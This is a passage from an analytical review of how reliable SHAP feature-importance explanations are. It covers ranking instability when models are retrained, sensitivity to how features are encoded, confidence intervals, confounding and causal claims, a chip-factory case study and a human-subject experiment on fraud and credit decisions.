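Unlike the ranking theorem, this result rests on added axioms about how boosting works. Under one axiom, a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Under another, the leading feature captures everything the two features have in common. The researchers tested the formula on simulated data by counting splits. At ρ = 0.95 they found ratios between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth, so the formula's estimate was too high by a factor of four to eight. A single split divides cases into only two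 groups, so it can't capture all of a feature's information. With a correction for this, the formula fits trees with one split well but is still only a rough guide for deeper ones.

Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The check shows that the ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. The ranking theorem does not depend on any of these axioms.

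### Flip rates on real data

The Wisconsin breast cancer dataset has 569 cases and 30 measurements of cell nuclei, many of which describe size in different ways. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on it and compared their importance rankings. In the table, "worst" is the dataset's label for the largest values in a sample.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
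| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The highest possible flip rate is about 50%. The paper states that published studies treat the order of the first four pairs as stable, but it doesn't name those studies. A study that ranks worst perimeter above worst area may describe its own model correctly, but another team would have only slightly more than an even chance of finding the same order.

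These figures overstate the effect of retraining alone, because each run also used a different split between training and test data. Across these runs, 162 of the 435 pairs had flip rates above 10%. When the split stayed fixed and only the seed changed, 102 pairs did.

XGBoost involves no randomness if every tree uses all rows and columns, so all 50 seeds give identical rankings. That makes a ranking reproducible but no less arbitrary. With the seed fixed and each model trained on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were still unstable.

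A ranking is fragile when features are both correlated and similarly important; correlation alone isn't enough. In data on 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions. This pair and the two other correlated pairs were all stable.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common this is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. The flip rate here was the share of models that disagreed with the majority about which feature in a pair ranked higher. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

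The 68% is a share of datasets, not of rankings or published conclusions. A dataset counts toward it even if its only unstable pair is near the bottom of a list of 100 features. Most of the datasets come from a benchmark suite for machine-learning research, and Caraker and colleagues caution that applied teams that remove redundant features may see less instability.

The paper also calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models can miss an unstable pair. However, it gives the survey's power as about 60% in one place and 32% in another. Both figures seem to describe a pair whose true flip rate is exactly 10%. The chance that at least two of 20 models reverse such a pair is 61%, and the chance that at least three do is 32%. The survey requires at least three reversals, so 32% is the relevant figure.

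But chance can also make a dataset look unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of passing the threshold. If 20 such pairs were independent, at least one would pass about 80% of the time. The 68% could therefore be too high or too low, and part of the difference between small and large datasets may come from the number of pairs tested.

### Stable rankings, and changes of model type

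Some importance rankings barely change when a model is retrained. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted goal differences from 17 match statistics, such as shots on target and tackles, using about 5,400 matches from the top European leagues. They trained each type of model with five random seeds and compared the SHAP rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. The average correlation was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

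Some features can change places even when the rank correlation is high. With 17 features, four separate swaps between neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of 0.990. So the broad order of the football statistics is stable, but a claim that the fifth matters more than the sixth might not hold.

The same models gave less consistent results for 17 matches of a Taiwanese university team. The random forests' results remained consistent (0.988), but the average for the neural networks fell to 0.231. Tsai and colleagues suggest that university football may have no stable ranking of what matters. A simpler explanation is that the networks were not trained on such matches and extrapolated differently from one another.

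Changing the type of model can alter a ranking more than changing the seed. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (Mahdian, Ender and Pardy, 2026) trained 21 models to predict fibre diameter from four settings, using data from 96 experiments that drew thin fibres from a polymer solution with high voltage. Solution concentration ranked first in all 21, which fits the physics because concentration determines how thick the liquid is.

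The average rank correlation between models was 0.584, slightly below the 0.6 expected if every model put concentration first and ordered the other three settings at random. Flow rate, voltage and distance had average ranks of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported any of the three as the second most important setting. The models also differed in accuracy, so some of the disagreement may come from poor models that a careful team would have rejected.

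### Recoding a feature

Researchers also make choices about the data before training, such as whether to enter age in years or in ranges. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effect of this choice with American census data and XGBoost models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they grouped ages into ranges and retrained the model, age's importance rank changed by up to 20 places for some people. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

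The scores may be correct despite these changes, because a model that receives only broad age ranges has less information about age and may rely on it less. The ranking then depends on how researchers coded age, a decision that many papers mention only briefly, if at all.

In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and recoded only the data used for the explanation. They searched for age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible, as a company might do before an audit. The search lowered age's average rank, and in at least 88% of cases the scores still added up to the model's original decision. In a model of public health insurance coverage, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

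Patel (2026) shows in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that, with a fixed model, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as if the person and everyone in the background data really had the recoded ages. In the earlier stroke example, a patient aged 70 got an age score of 2 against a clinic average of 65. If the software replaces 70 with 75, the midpoint of a ten-year range, and the average stays at 65, the score doubles to 4, which is the correct score for a patient who is actually 75.

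Patel's own experiment found milder effects. He trained a random forest on an older census dataset and explained its predictions for 120 people, with ages grouped into 3, 5 or 10 ranges. The age scores changed by more than KernelSHAP's sampling noise in all six versions. But the rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation with the original above 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The two studies are compatible. Hwang and colleagues searched for harmful codings and emphasize the largest shifts among tens of thousands of people, while Patel reports typical shifts under ordinary codings.

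### Sampling error in the scores

Caraker and colleagues also compared KernelSHAP's run-to-run variation with the effect of retraining on the breast cancer data. They computed importance scores for a single neural network 20 times, each time with a different sample of 50 background rows. About 11% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. That share fell to 4% with 200 background rows. When they trained 20 different networks instead, the share was 87%.

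More computation can therefore remove most of the sampling error but does little about the larger problem. For neural networks, the *Verified SHAP* algorithm of Boetius and colleagues can replace the estimate with guaranteed limits. It calculates the least and the most that a feature could add to any group in a large set of groups, then splits the set into smaller ones until the limits are close enough. If the limits for two features don't overlap, their order in that prediction is certain for that network and background, but retraining the network may still reverse it.

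### Testing whether two features differ

Caraker and colleagues propose a test that requires several trained models. For each model, the researcher subtracts one feature's mean absolute score from the other's. If D is the average of these differences, s their standard deviation and M the number of models, then

Z = |D| / (s / √M)

If Z is below 1.96, the researcher should not rely on the order. The same quantities predict the flip rate, which is the share of models that reverse the usual order. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the flip rate is Φ(−|D|/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In a check on 1,325 pairs from six datasets, this formula worked well when |D|/s was above 0.5. Below that, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the actual rate was 18%.

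In the hypertension study, copper scored 0.06 higher than body mass index. Suppose this were the average difference across retrained models, with an invented standard deviation of 0.1. Then |D|/s would be 0.6, and about 27% of models would put body mass index first. Z would be about 1.3 with 5 models and 3.0 with 25, so the pair would fail the test with 5 models and pass it with 25, although the flip rate is the same.

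The paper claims that a Z of at least 1.96 keeps the flip rate to roughly 2.5%. But its own formula gives a flip rate of 35% for a Z of 1.96 from 25 models. A high Z shows that the average order is unlikely to be due to chance, but the next model may well produce a different order. Readers need the flip rate itself to judge a ranking from a single model.

### Averaging over models

As their main remedy, Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's mean absolute scores across them, and reporting a tie where the test finds no clear difference. On simulated data with correlated features, this reduced the flip rate within groups of related features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Recomputing the scores of one model on resampled cases made no difference.

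The number of models needed depends on the pair. To get the order of the averages right 95% of the time, a researcher needs about

M = 2.71 × s² / D²

models. This comes to 8 for the copper example, but about 120 for worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data. Averages over 25 models still flipped that pair 30% of the time. The paper reports a flip rate of zero for averages over 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so these averages presumably all used the same models and couldn't disagree. The formula predicts that such an average would still have the wrong order about 14% of the time.

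If two features are interchangeable, their averages over any number of models will still differ slightly by chance, and each order will be equally likely. To get a tie, the analyst has to decide not to order the pair, which gives up completeness in the theorem's sense. This loses little useful information, because the order would change with the next model anyway.

Researchers can instead report the importance of a group of related features, which is much more stable. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, two features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, while features from different groups did so in fewer than 2%. A breast cancer study could report that size measurements ranked high as a group, without ranking them against each other.

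Averaging also changes what the ranking measures. Averaged scores describe what models trained in this way tend to rely on, which may not match what any single model relies on. If x₁ scores 3 and x₂ scores 1 in half the models, and the reverse in the other half, both averages are 2, although no model relies on the two features equally. A bank that has to explain a decision needs the scores of the model it used, even if the main reason would have been different under another model, as in the paper's simulation of loan denials.

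For a claim about the data, the average is usually the better choice, because it removes random variation from training. But models that differ only in their seed are trained on the same patients, and a different sample of patients could shift all of them together. Models of one type also share its biases. If boosted trees are biased towards finely graded measurements over yes-or-no features, averaging 25 of them will preserve that bias.

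### Intervals for SHAP scores

One way to include the uncertainty from the choice of patients is to resample the rows with replacement, refit the model and repeat. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *RoSHAP* why this matters when there are many features and few cases. They trained three models to classify cancers by gene activity, each on a different split of the same data. All three classified their test cases perfectly, but their three top-ranked genes differed.

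In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried any signal, a single SHAP run gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero. Over 1,000 refitted models, the same feature ranked first. Xiang and colleagues rank features by

(1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the feature's total score is zero, m is the median of its nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation of its totals. This rewards features that are used often, score highly and vary little. It also mixes importance with stability. If neither feature ever scores zero, one with m = 4 and s = 0.2 gets 80, while one with m = 10 and s = 2 gets only 50, although its typical contribution is larger. Reporting the spread of each feature's scores next to its average would keep the two apart.

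Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, provide intervals for individual patients' scores. They point out that existing methods mostly measure the uncertainty of scores for a fixed model and leave out uncertainty about the model itself. Their method, RuleSHAP, fits a Bayesian regression on the original features and on yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, such as "age above 60 and glucose above 6". This regression produces many plausible sets of coefficients instead of one. Each set gives the patient a slightly different score, and the range of these scores forms the interval.

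If the rules were generated from the same patients' outcomes as the coefficients, they would fit those patients too well and make the intervals too narrow. Spadaccini and colleagues therefore generate the rules from artificial outcomes, created by adding random noise to a random forest's predictions. They used the method to study cholesterol and blood pressure in a large health cohort. RuleSHAP's intervals apply only to its own model, so a team that has already fitted XGBoost can't simply add them to its chart.

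Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, avoid the disagreement between models by choosing a different target. They construct confidence intervals for

θ = E|φ(X)|

where φ is a feature's interventional score for the true average outcome given all the features, not for any fitted model. There is only one such function, so θ has one correct value. Fitted models serve only to estimate it.

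Averaging a fitted model's absolute scores gives a biased estimate of θ, partly because if a feature's true scores are all zero, small errors in either direction become positive when the signs are dropped. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that correct for errors in the fitted model and in the estimated scores. They also replace the absolute value with a smooth curve near zero, because the usual theory fails at the sharp corner there. With enough data, the resulting estimate follows a normal distribution around θ, which gives a confidence interval.

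The guarantee depends on a condition that correlated features can violate. If we combine some values from one person with the remaining values from another, the resulting row must be possible in the population, and such rows must not be too much more common among the combinations than among real people. An exact copy of a feature violates this condition. For two features with a joint normal distribution, it holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 71 of the 77 datasets in the survey by Caraker and colleagues had at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. Real measurements have upper and lower limits, so the condition may hold even at higher correlations, but the intervals are then likely to be wide.

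## Whether an explained model supports claims about the world

A SHAP ranking can have a stated value function and remain stable after retraining, yet still describe only a model. Readers of the hypertension study want to know about copper in people's blood. For the ranking to support a claim about that, the explanation has to fit the model and the model has to fit the world. Misleading zeros and wrong slopes are cases where the explanation doesn't fit the model. Even when every score is exact, the model can fail to fit the world.

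What it takes to support a claim about the world with an explained model depends on the claim. For a claim about the data, the model must have learned how the variables are associated in the population. A causal claim also requires a reason to think that changing the variable would change the outcome.

### Simulations with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct ranking with real data, so Wang, Ragodos and colleagues generated data from their own equations for *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024). They were concerned about business research, where they judged that 42.5% of 181 papers treated scores from SHAP or LIME, a similar method, as evidence about the data.

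In their introductory example, ten features with linear effects determine whether each of 5,000 simulated people downloads an app. The features are standardised, so their coefficients are directly comparable. Privacy concern has a coefficient of −2.0, technical skill 1.2 and peer influence 0.8, and the rest are smaller. An XGBoost model trained on these data was right about 72% of the time, and its SHAP plot ranked peer influence first. A company that took the plot as a ranking of what drives downloads would start with the third-strongest driver. The misranking may be partly because technical skill and privacy concern have a correlation of 0.63 and opposite effects. These effects partly cancel in most people, so a model loses little accuracy if it underestimates both effects.

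For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues built 81 datasets with 10, 20 or 30 features and different amounts of correlation, curvature and interaction. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, kept the most accurate one and compared its SHAP scores with the truth in two ways. They tested direction by moving one feature of a case up or down and checking whether the feature's score and the true outcome changed in the same direction. They tested ranking by calculating the rank correlation between the features' mean absolute scores in the fitted model and in the true equation.

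On average, SHAP did well on both measures, but the rank correlation fell to about 0.5 in the worst datasets. A researcher with real data can't tell whether their dataset is one of these.

The direction measure compares two scores instead of using the sign of one. Even in a perfect linear model, the sign of a single score depends on which side of the mean the person is on. Dividing the score by the person's difference from the mean corrects for this, but when the person is very close to the mean, a tiny sampling error in the score becomes a large error in the coefficient. The division also fails for curved models. In the earlier model x², dividing the score at x = 0.5 by 0.5 gives −0.17, although the slope there is 1. Where the division works, it gives the coefficient of the fitted model, which may not be the true one.

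Correlation, curvature and interactions all made the scores less accurate, and correlation had the largest effect. The number of features hardly mattered. Each dataset had only one pair of correlated features, which is mild compared with most medical data. But in a third of the datasets, the two features were exact copies with separate true coefficients, which no method could recover because the data contain information only about their sum.

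Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of interactions to ambiguity, since more kinds of model can fit complicated data equally well. But some of the effect must come from the Shapley formula itself. If the true equation is y = x₁ + x₁x₂, with independent features that average 0, then raising x₁ by 1 for a person with x₂ = −1.5 lowers y by 0.5. The Shapley score of x₁ rises by 0.25, because it includes only half of the interaction, so even a perfect model would fail the direction test.

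The researchers trained XGBoost models on each dataset, with accuracy ranging from 70–75% to 85–90%. Each increase of five percentage points in accuracy raised SHAP's direction measure by about 0.10. But feature rankings could still differ among the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, a feature ranked first in one of these models and eleventh in another.

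Such disagreement is a useful warning that the ranking may be wrong. Across the datasets, the more the ten models agreed about the ranking, the closer it was to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement about predictions was barely correlated with the ranking's accuracy (0.09). It is less clear whether averaging the ten explanations helps. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction measure, but its appendix reports a significant decline.

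These simulations favour SHAP in one respect. The listed features and a little noise fully determine the outcome, so no unmeasured variable can bias all ten models at once. In real data, models can agree because they share an error.

### Which population quantity a score estimates

An accurate model can support claims about the data if the researcher first decides which fact about the population to estimate. An invented cohort illustrates the options. Half the people have high blood copper and half have a high salt intake, independently of each other. The table shows what share of each group develops hypertension.

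| | Low salt | High salt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low copper** | 11% | 21% |
| **High copper** | 29% | 39% |

The average risk is 25%. No model with these two inputs can do better than one that outputs these four numbers. The effects are additive and the features are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP both give copper a score of plus or minus 9 percentage points and salt a score of plus or minus 5. The scores correctly imply that, in the data, people with high copper developed hypertension more often, by 18 percentage points.

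If importance were reported as percentages, as in some of the environmental studies, copper would get 64% and salt 36%. Readers can easily mistake these shares of the movement in the model's output for shares of the disease. A method called SAGE measures something closer to what readers have in mind. It uses the Shapley formula but defines the payoff for a group of features as how much knowing them reduces the model's average prediction error. If the model is exact and the error is squared, this payoff is the variance in the outcome that the group can predict.

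In the cohort, the outcome is 1 for people who develop hypertension and 0 for the others, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Copper predicts 0.09² = 0.0081 of it, or 4.3%, and salt predicts 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1.3%. Copper still ranks above salt, but more than 94% of the variation in who falls ill is unrelated to either feature. SAGE also penalises fitting noise. A feature that moves the predictions a lot without making them more accurate has a high mean absolute score, but its SAGE value on new patients will be near zero or negative.

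Different calculations on an exact model estimate different facts:

| Calculation | What it estimates in the population |
|---|---|
| Changing one input and running the model | The difference in average outcome between people who differ in that feature and match on all the others |
| Conditional SHAP | How much the expected outcome shifts when the person's value becomes known, averaged over the orders of learning the features |
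| Interventional SHAP | How the average outcome divides among the features when values from different people are mixed |
| SAGE | The feature's share of the predictable variation in the outcome |

The interventional quantity describes the population only if the mixed rows can occur in it. The confidence intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues require the same condition.

All four depend on the model being close to exact, and accuracy figures are a poor guide to whether it is. Wang and colleagues call high accuracy a necessary condition for scores that match the truth. This holds for most of their simulations, which contain almost no noise. In the cohort, the best possible model predicts individuals badly because hypertension depends mostly on things the model doesn't include, yet its scores are exactly right about the population. The AUC of 0.79 in the Iranian study could come from a nearly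 perfect model of a noisy outcome or a flawed model of a predictable one. Checking predicted risks against observed rates in many subgroups, or comparing very different kinds of model, would be more informative.

### Whether an explanation holds in a new year

A claim about the data usually extends beyond the people or places in the dataset. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, tested this kind of extension with maize trials that ran for many years across North America. Their explanation is a list of 16 numbers, one for each environmental condition, such as heat during flowering or water in the soil. A regression supplies the sign of each number, and SHAP importance in an XGBoost model supplies its weight, so the study doesn't test SHAP scores alone.

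They built one explanation from five years of trials and another from the following year's trials, then compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the numbers in both explanations have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for every year from 2019 to 2023, then finalized their methods before testing 2024.

One explanation, which concerned the average yield of all maize varieties in a field, carried over well, with a median similarity of 0.83 in the first five tests. For 2024 the researchers forecast a similarity of 0.831, with a range of 0.755 to 0.942, and the result was 0.811. They also predicted 16 signs, of which 14 were correct.

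The other explanation was about which conditions make yield change more steeply along the main axis of genetic differences between the varieties. Its median similarity was 0.30, with 0.82 in 2019, 0.006 in 2020 and 0.27 in 2024. A breeder who used this explanation to choose varieties for next year's weather would have had little support for the choice in most years.

Resampling the data from a single period would not have revealed the problem, because the rebuilt genetic explanation stayed much the same, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.95 in the tests for 2020 to 2023. Its similarity to the next year's explanation was between 0.01 and 0.36. Random splits of the data also made the explanation look more stable than it was. When the researchers mixed fields from all years before splitting them, the similarity reached 0.51, because both halves contained the same years' weather.

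Finer claims don't always fail in this way. For grain moisture rather than yield, the genetic explanation carried over almost as well as the general one (0.86 compared with 0.91).

In a check added afterwards, the researchers compared the old and new orders of importance. Even for average yield in 2024, where the overall similarity was 0.81, the rank correlation was only 0.39, and three of the top five conditions were the same. For the genetic explanation, the rank correlation was −0.70, and the top fives shared no conditions. The signs of effects thus carried over better than the order of importance, which is what most SHAP papers report. Chance probably accounts for some of the reshuffling, because there were only 22 eligible fields in 2024 and the 16 conditions are correlated. But many applied studies rank a similar number of correlated features and have no second year of data.

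### A high score for a variable with no effect

In the invented cohort, people with high copper developed hypertension more often. The dataset doesn't record chronic inflammation, which half of the cohort has and which raises both blood copper and the risk of hypertension. Copper itself has no effect on that risk. Of those with inflammation, 80% have high copper, compared with 20% of the others. Salt does cause hypertension and is unrelated to inflammation.

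| | Low salt | High salt |
|---|---|---|
| **No inflammation** | 5% | 15% |
| **Inflammation** | 35% | 45% |

This produces exactly the risks in the earlier table. For example, 80% of people with high copper and low salt have inflammation and 20% don't, so the group's risk is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 5% = 29%.

The model's four predictions are therefore correct, its scores are exact, and copper ranks above salt. If a health service reduced everyone's salt intake to the low level, the average risk would fall from 25% to 20%, as the model predicts. If it reduced everyone's copper to the low level, the model predicts a fall to 16%, but the risk would stay at 25%, so the top-ranked feature is useless as a target.

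Testing the model on more patients from the same population would not reveal the mistake, and neither would testing it at a second hospital where inflammation is equally common and raises copper just as much. The model would pass both tests because it predicts correctly for people whose copper levels nobody has altered.

Adding inflammation to the dataset corrects copper's interventional score but not its conditional score. The best model then uses inflammation and salt and ignores copper, so copper's interventional score is 0. But for a person with inflammation and high copper, learning the copper level first raises the expected risk from 25% to 34%, while learning it after the inflammation adds nothing. Copper's conditional score is the average of these two changes, 4.5 percentage points, even though copper neither affects the disease nor enters the model's calculation.

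Including more variables can also hide a real cause. If salt raises the risk of hypertension only by making the body retain fluid, and the model includes an exact measurement of fluid retention, the best model does not use salt. Salt's interventional score is then 0, although eating less of it would still prevent hypertension. Researchers who choose inputs for predictive accuracy will usually include some variables that lie between a cause and its effect.

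SHAP can't distinguish these situations, because it receives only a model and some rows of data. The difference lies in how the data arose. If the people in the cohort had been assigned high or low copper at random, both groups would have had the same share of people with inflammation and the same risk of 25%. The best model would have ignored copper, and copper's score would have been 0. The same software would therefore have given the right causal answer about copper in a randomised trial.

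### Perfect accuracy and a perfect explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations can't close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Scientists judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so no combination of the two can justify a claim about that.

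DeGrave and colleagues studied networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. These markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

In the second case, a misleading feature, perhaps the way patients lie for the X-ray, accompanies the disease everywhere anyone can test. A model that uses the patient's position and a model that uses the lungs make the same predictions for all available patients, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Someone who knows enough about the disease to look for patients in whom the feature and the disease don't occur together has to find or create such cases, for example by using a ward that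 positions every patient the same way.

In the third case, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, so both are perfectly reliable. One works internally as the phenomenon does, and the other works differently. Each has a faithful explanation. A scientist who takes the first model's explanation as an account of the phenomenon is right only by luck, because a scientist who does the same with the second model's explanation has equally good grounds and is wrong.

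This last case fits methods that trace a network's internal steps better than it fits SHAP, which uses only a model's outputs. Two models that give the same output for every input get the same SHAP scores, even if their internal structures differ, provided the value function and background are the same. The scores therefore don't describe internal structure.

Whether the scores support causal conclusions depends on how the model agrees with the phenomenon. In the cohort, the model agrees perfectly with the average outcome of people who happen to have given levels of copper and salt, but that isn't enough to support a causal conclusion. A model could also agree with what would happen if someone set the inputs to given values. The health service could then correctly find the effect of a change by running the model. Oh and Jin use "structure" to cover mechanism as well as causal and counterfactual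 relations. Their third case supports the conclusion about mechanism, but people could use a model of this second kind to answer many causal questions without learning any mechanism from it.

Explaining a correct model would not settle every claim about the world. Suppose an outcome equals x₁ + x₂ and the two features are correlated. If x₁ causes x₂, so that raising x₁ by 1 also raises x₂ by 1, the outcome rises by 2. If something else causes both, raising x₁ by 1 raises the outcome by only 1. The data can look identical in the two cases. In both, the model x₁ + x₂ predicts exactly what happens when someone sets both features, and its SHAP scores are the same. A doctor who wants to predict the effect of a drug that raises x₁ therefore also needs to know whether x₁ causes x₂.

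Evidence that a model predicts the results of interventions comes from experiments or from assumptions about what causes what, and here Oh and Jin's main point holds. They consider a defense of explanation methods, that researchers could build causal assumptions into the model from the start. They answer that the explanation would then describe real causes, but only because the researchers had put them there. This is fair, but it applies to every method of drawing causal conclusions from observational data. Interpreting a regression coefficient causally also requires assumptions about confounding. SHAP studies differ mainly in that they seldom state such assumptions.

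### Scores as a source of hypotheses

The philosopher Emily Sullivan defends a more modest use of opaque models. As Oh and Jin present her view, a model can provide a "how-possibly" explanation, which identifies a possible cause without establishing that it is the actual one. Scientists have long learned from idealised models that resemble their subjects very little, so a neural network can be useful without working like the thing it predicts. It does need a suitable link to that thing, which evidence from outside the model can provide.

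Oh and Jin accept this use, but only if a high-scoring feature fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. They add this condition because nothing in the model distinguishes a promising feature from an accident of the training data. The condition excludes few hypotheses, since being testable is enough. Copper would qualify, for example, because researchers could test whether lowering it prevents hypertension. The condition also doesn't help a laboratory that can afford only two experiments choose which features to test. SHAP's practical value here depends on how often its suggestions turn out to be right, compared with those of simpler methods.

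*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes one well-documented success, a collaboration with Hitachi ABB, a maker of power semiconductors that was losing many transistor chips to defects. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model to predict the yield of working chips from thousands of measurements generated across 200 processing steps, then added up the SHAP scores for each step. An implantation step ranked first, with an importance of 4.18, and an etching step ranked second, with 2.30.

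Nobody could adjust the measurements in these steps directly. The company's engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine was used, and the scores did differ between machines. In each of the two steps, one machine had a positive average score, while others had averages far below zero. This gave the factory two hypotheses that it could test by sending wafers (the discs that hold the chips) to the better machine in each step.

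The experiment split one new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six. All other steps were identical. The table gives the yield on the researchers' normalised scale.

| | Worse etching machine | Better etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse implantation machine** | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| **Better implantation machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Both changes helped, confirming both hypotheses. The engineers later found plausible physical causes. The worse implantation machines shed particles onto the wafers, and the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched them.

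SHAP's ranking of the steps did not match the sizes of the gains. Implantation, ranked first, produced a gain of 12.4, while etching, ranked second, produced 47.5. Senoner and colleagues explain that the bad implantation machines had handled more of the past production than the bad etching machines, which raised implantation's average score. That average helps show where past losses arose, but not how much a change helps a given wafer. The average scores of the individual machines did not predict the gains any better. The differences between the machines in the experiment were 15.8 points for implantation and 15.1 for etching, which would suggest nearly equal gains.

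The gains also weren't additive. Once the wafers went to the better etching machine, changing the implantation machine as well added only 0.3, which could easily be chance with six wafers per group. But a manager who had relied on the ranking and paid for the implantation change alone would have missed most of the benefit.

A Lasso, a simpler method, would have missed the etching step because it gave a nonzero coefficient to only one measurement, from the implantation step. A random forest led to the same two steps and the same two machines as the boosted trees.

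The company then applied the method to another chip, where it pointed to two etching steps that the usual tools, correlation analysis and expert judgement, had missed. After the company changed both steps, yield loss fell by 51.3%. This figure compares the months before and after the changes, without a control group, so other changes in the factory may have contributed.

Causal claims are easier to test in a factory than in a hospital. Engineers can reroute six wafers within days and hold everything else constant, and a wafer's earlier condition probably has little influence on which machine it goes to. Patients' copper levels depend on their diet, age and illnesses, and the outcome in the hypertension study took up to ten years to appear.

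## Use in medical and credit decisions

The engineers in the chip factory could test SHAP's suggestions before changing production, but a doctor looking at one patient's risk score or a lender reviewing one application usually has to decide without such a test. The explanation they need depends on the question they have to answer.

| Reader | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, loan officer or fraud analyst | Should I follow this prediction? | Evidence of when the model is right and when it is wrong |
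| Denied applicant | What counted against me? | Scores from the model that made the decision, for features it used |
| Denied applicant | What could I change to get approved? | The model's predictions for changed versions of the application |

SHAP directly addresses only the second question. For clinicians, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes the goal as appropriate reliance, which means following a model's recommendation when it is correct and overriding it when it is not. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it can help only indirectly. For instance, a nurse might notice that a high predicted risk rests mostly on a potassium value from a damaged blood sample. Experiments are needed to show whether people catch errors this way, and the paper describes the evidence as mixed.

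### An experiment with eight versions of SHAP

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from April 2026, is the largest study to compare SHAP versions using human readers. Most of its authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. In the experiment, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, which covered risk in pregnancy, German loan applications, home-equity credit lines, personal income and real card payments. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew a lot about machine learning and Shapley values, but few knew the subject matter of the datasets.

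For each case, the screen showed the model's risk score and how it compared with other cases. Except in a control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four features with the largest scores and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The layout stayed the same, and only the value function used to compute the feature scores changed.

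The table gives odds ratios from a statistical model that adjusts for case difficulty and participant experience. The ratios for correct decisions and confidence are relative to no explanation, so 1.58 means 58% higher odds. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How SHAP fills in unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
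| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With any value in the allowed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From background rows (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From a different background row for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From their distribution given the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From similar cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
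| From cases whose predictions lie in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy or sped up decisions, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The reported standard errors imply a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.1 for the interventional version and 0.8 to 1.7 for the version with the best result. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

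Confidence rose clearly with some versions of Shapley explanations, including the conditional one. The interventional version, which many applied studies use, raised the odds of higher confidence by only 11%, which could easily be chance. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore too strong.

The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but the paper doesn't compare how often people followed the model's wrong predictions with and without an explanation, which would measure the bias directly. Participants were much less likely to be right when the model's error was larger, which suggests that they relied on its score whichever explanation they saw.

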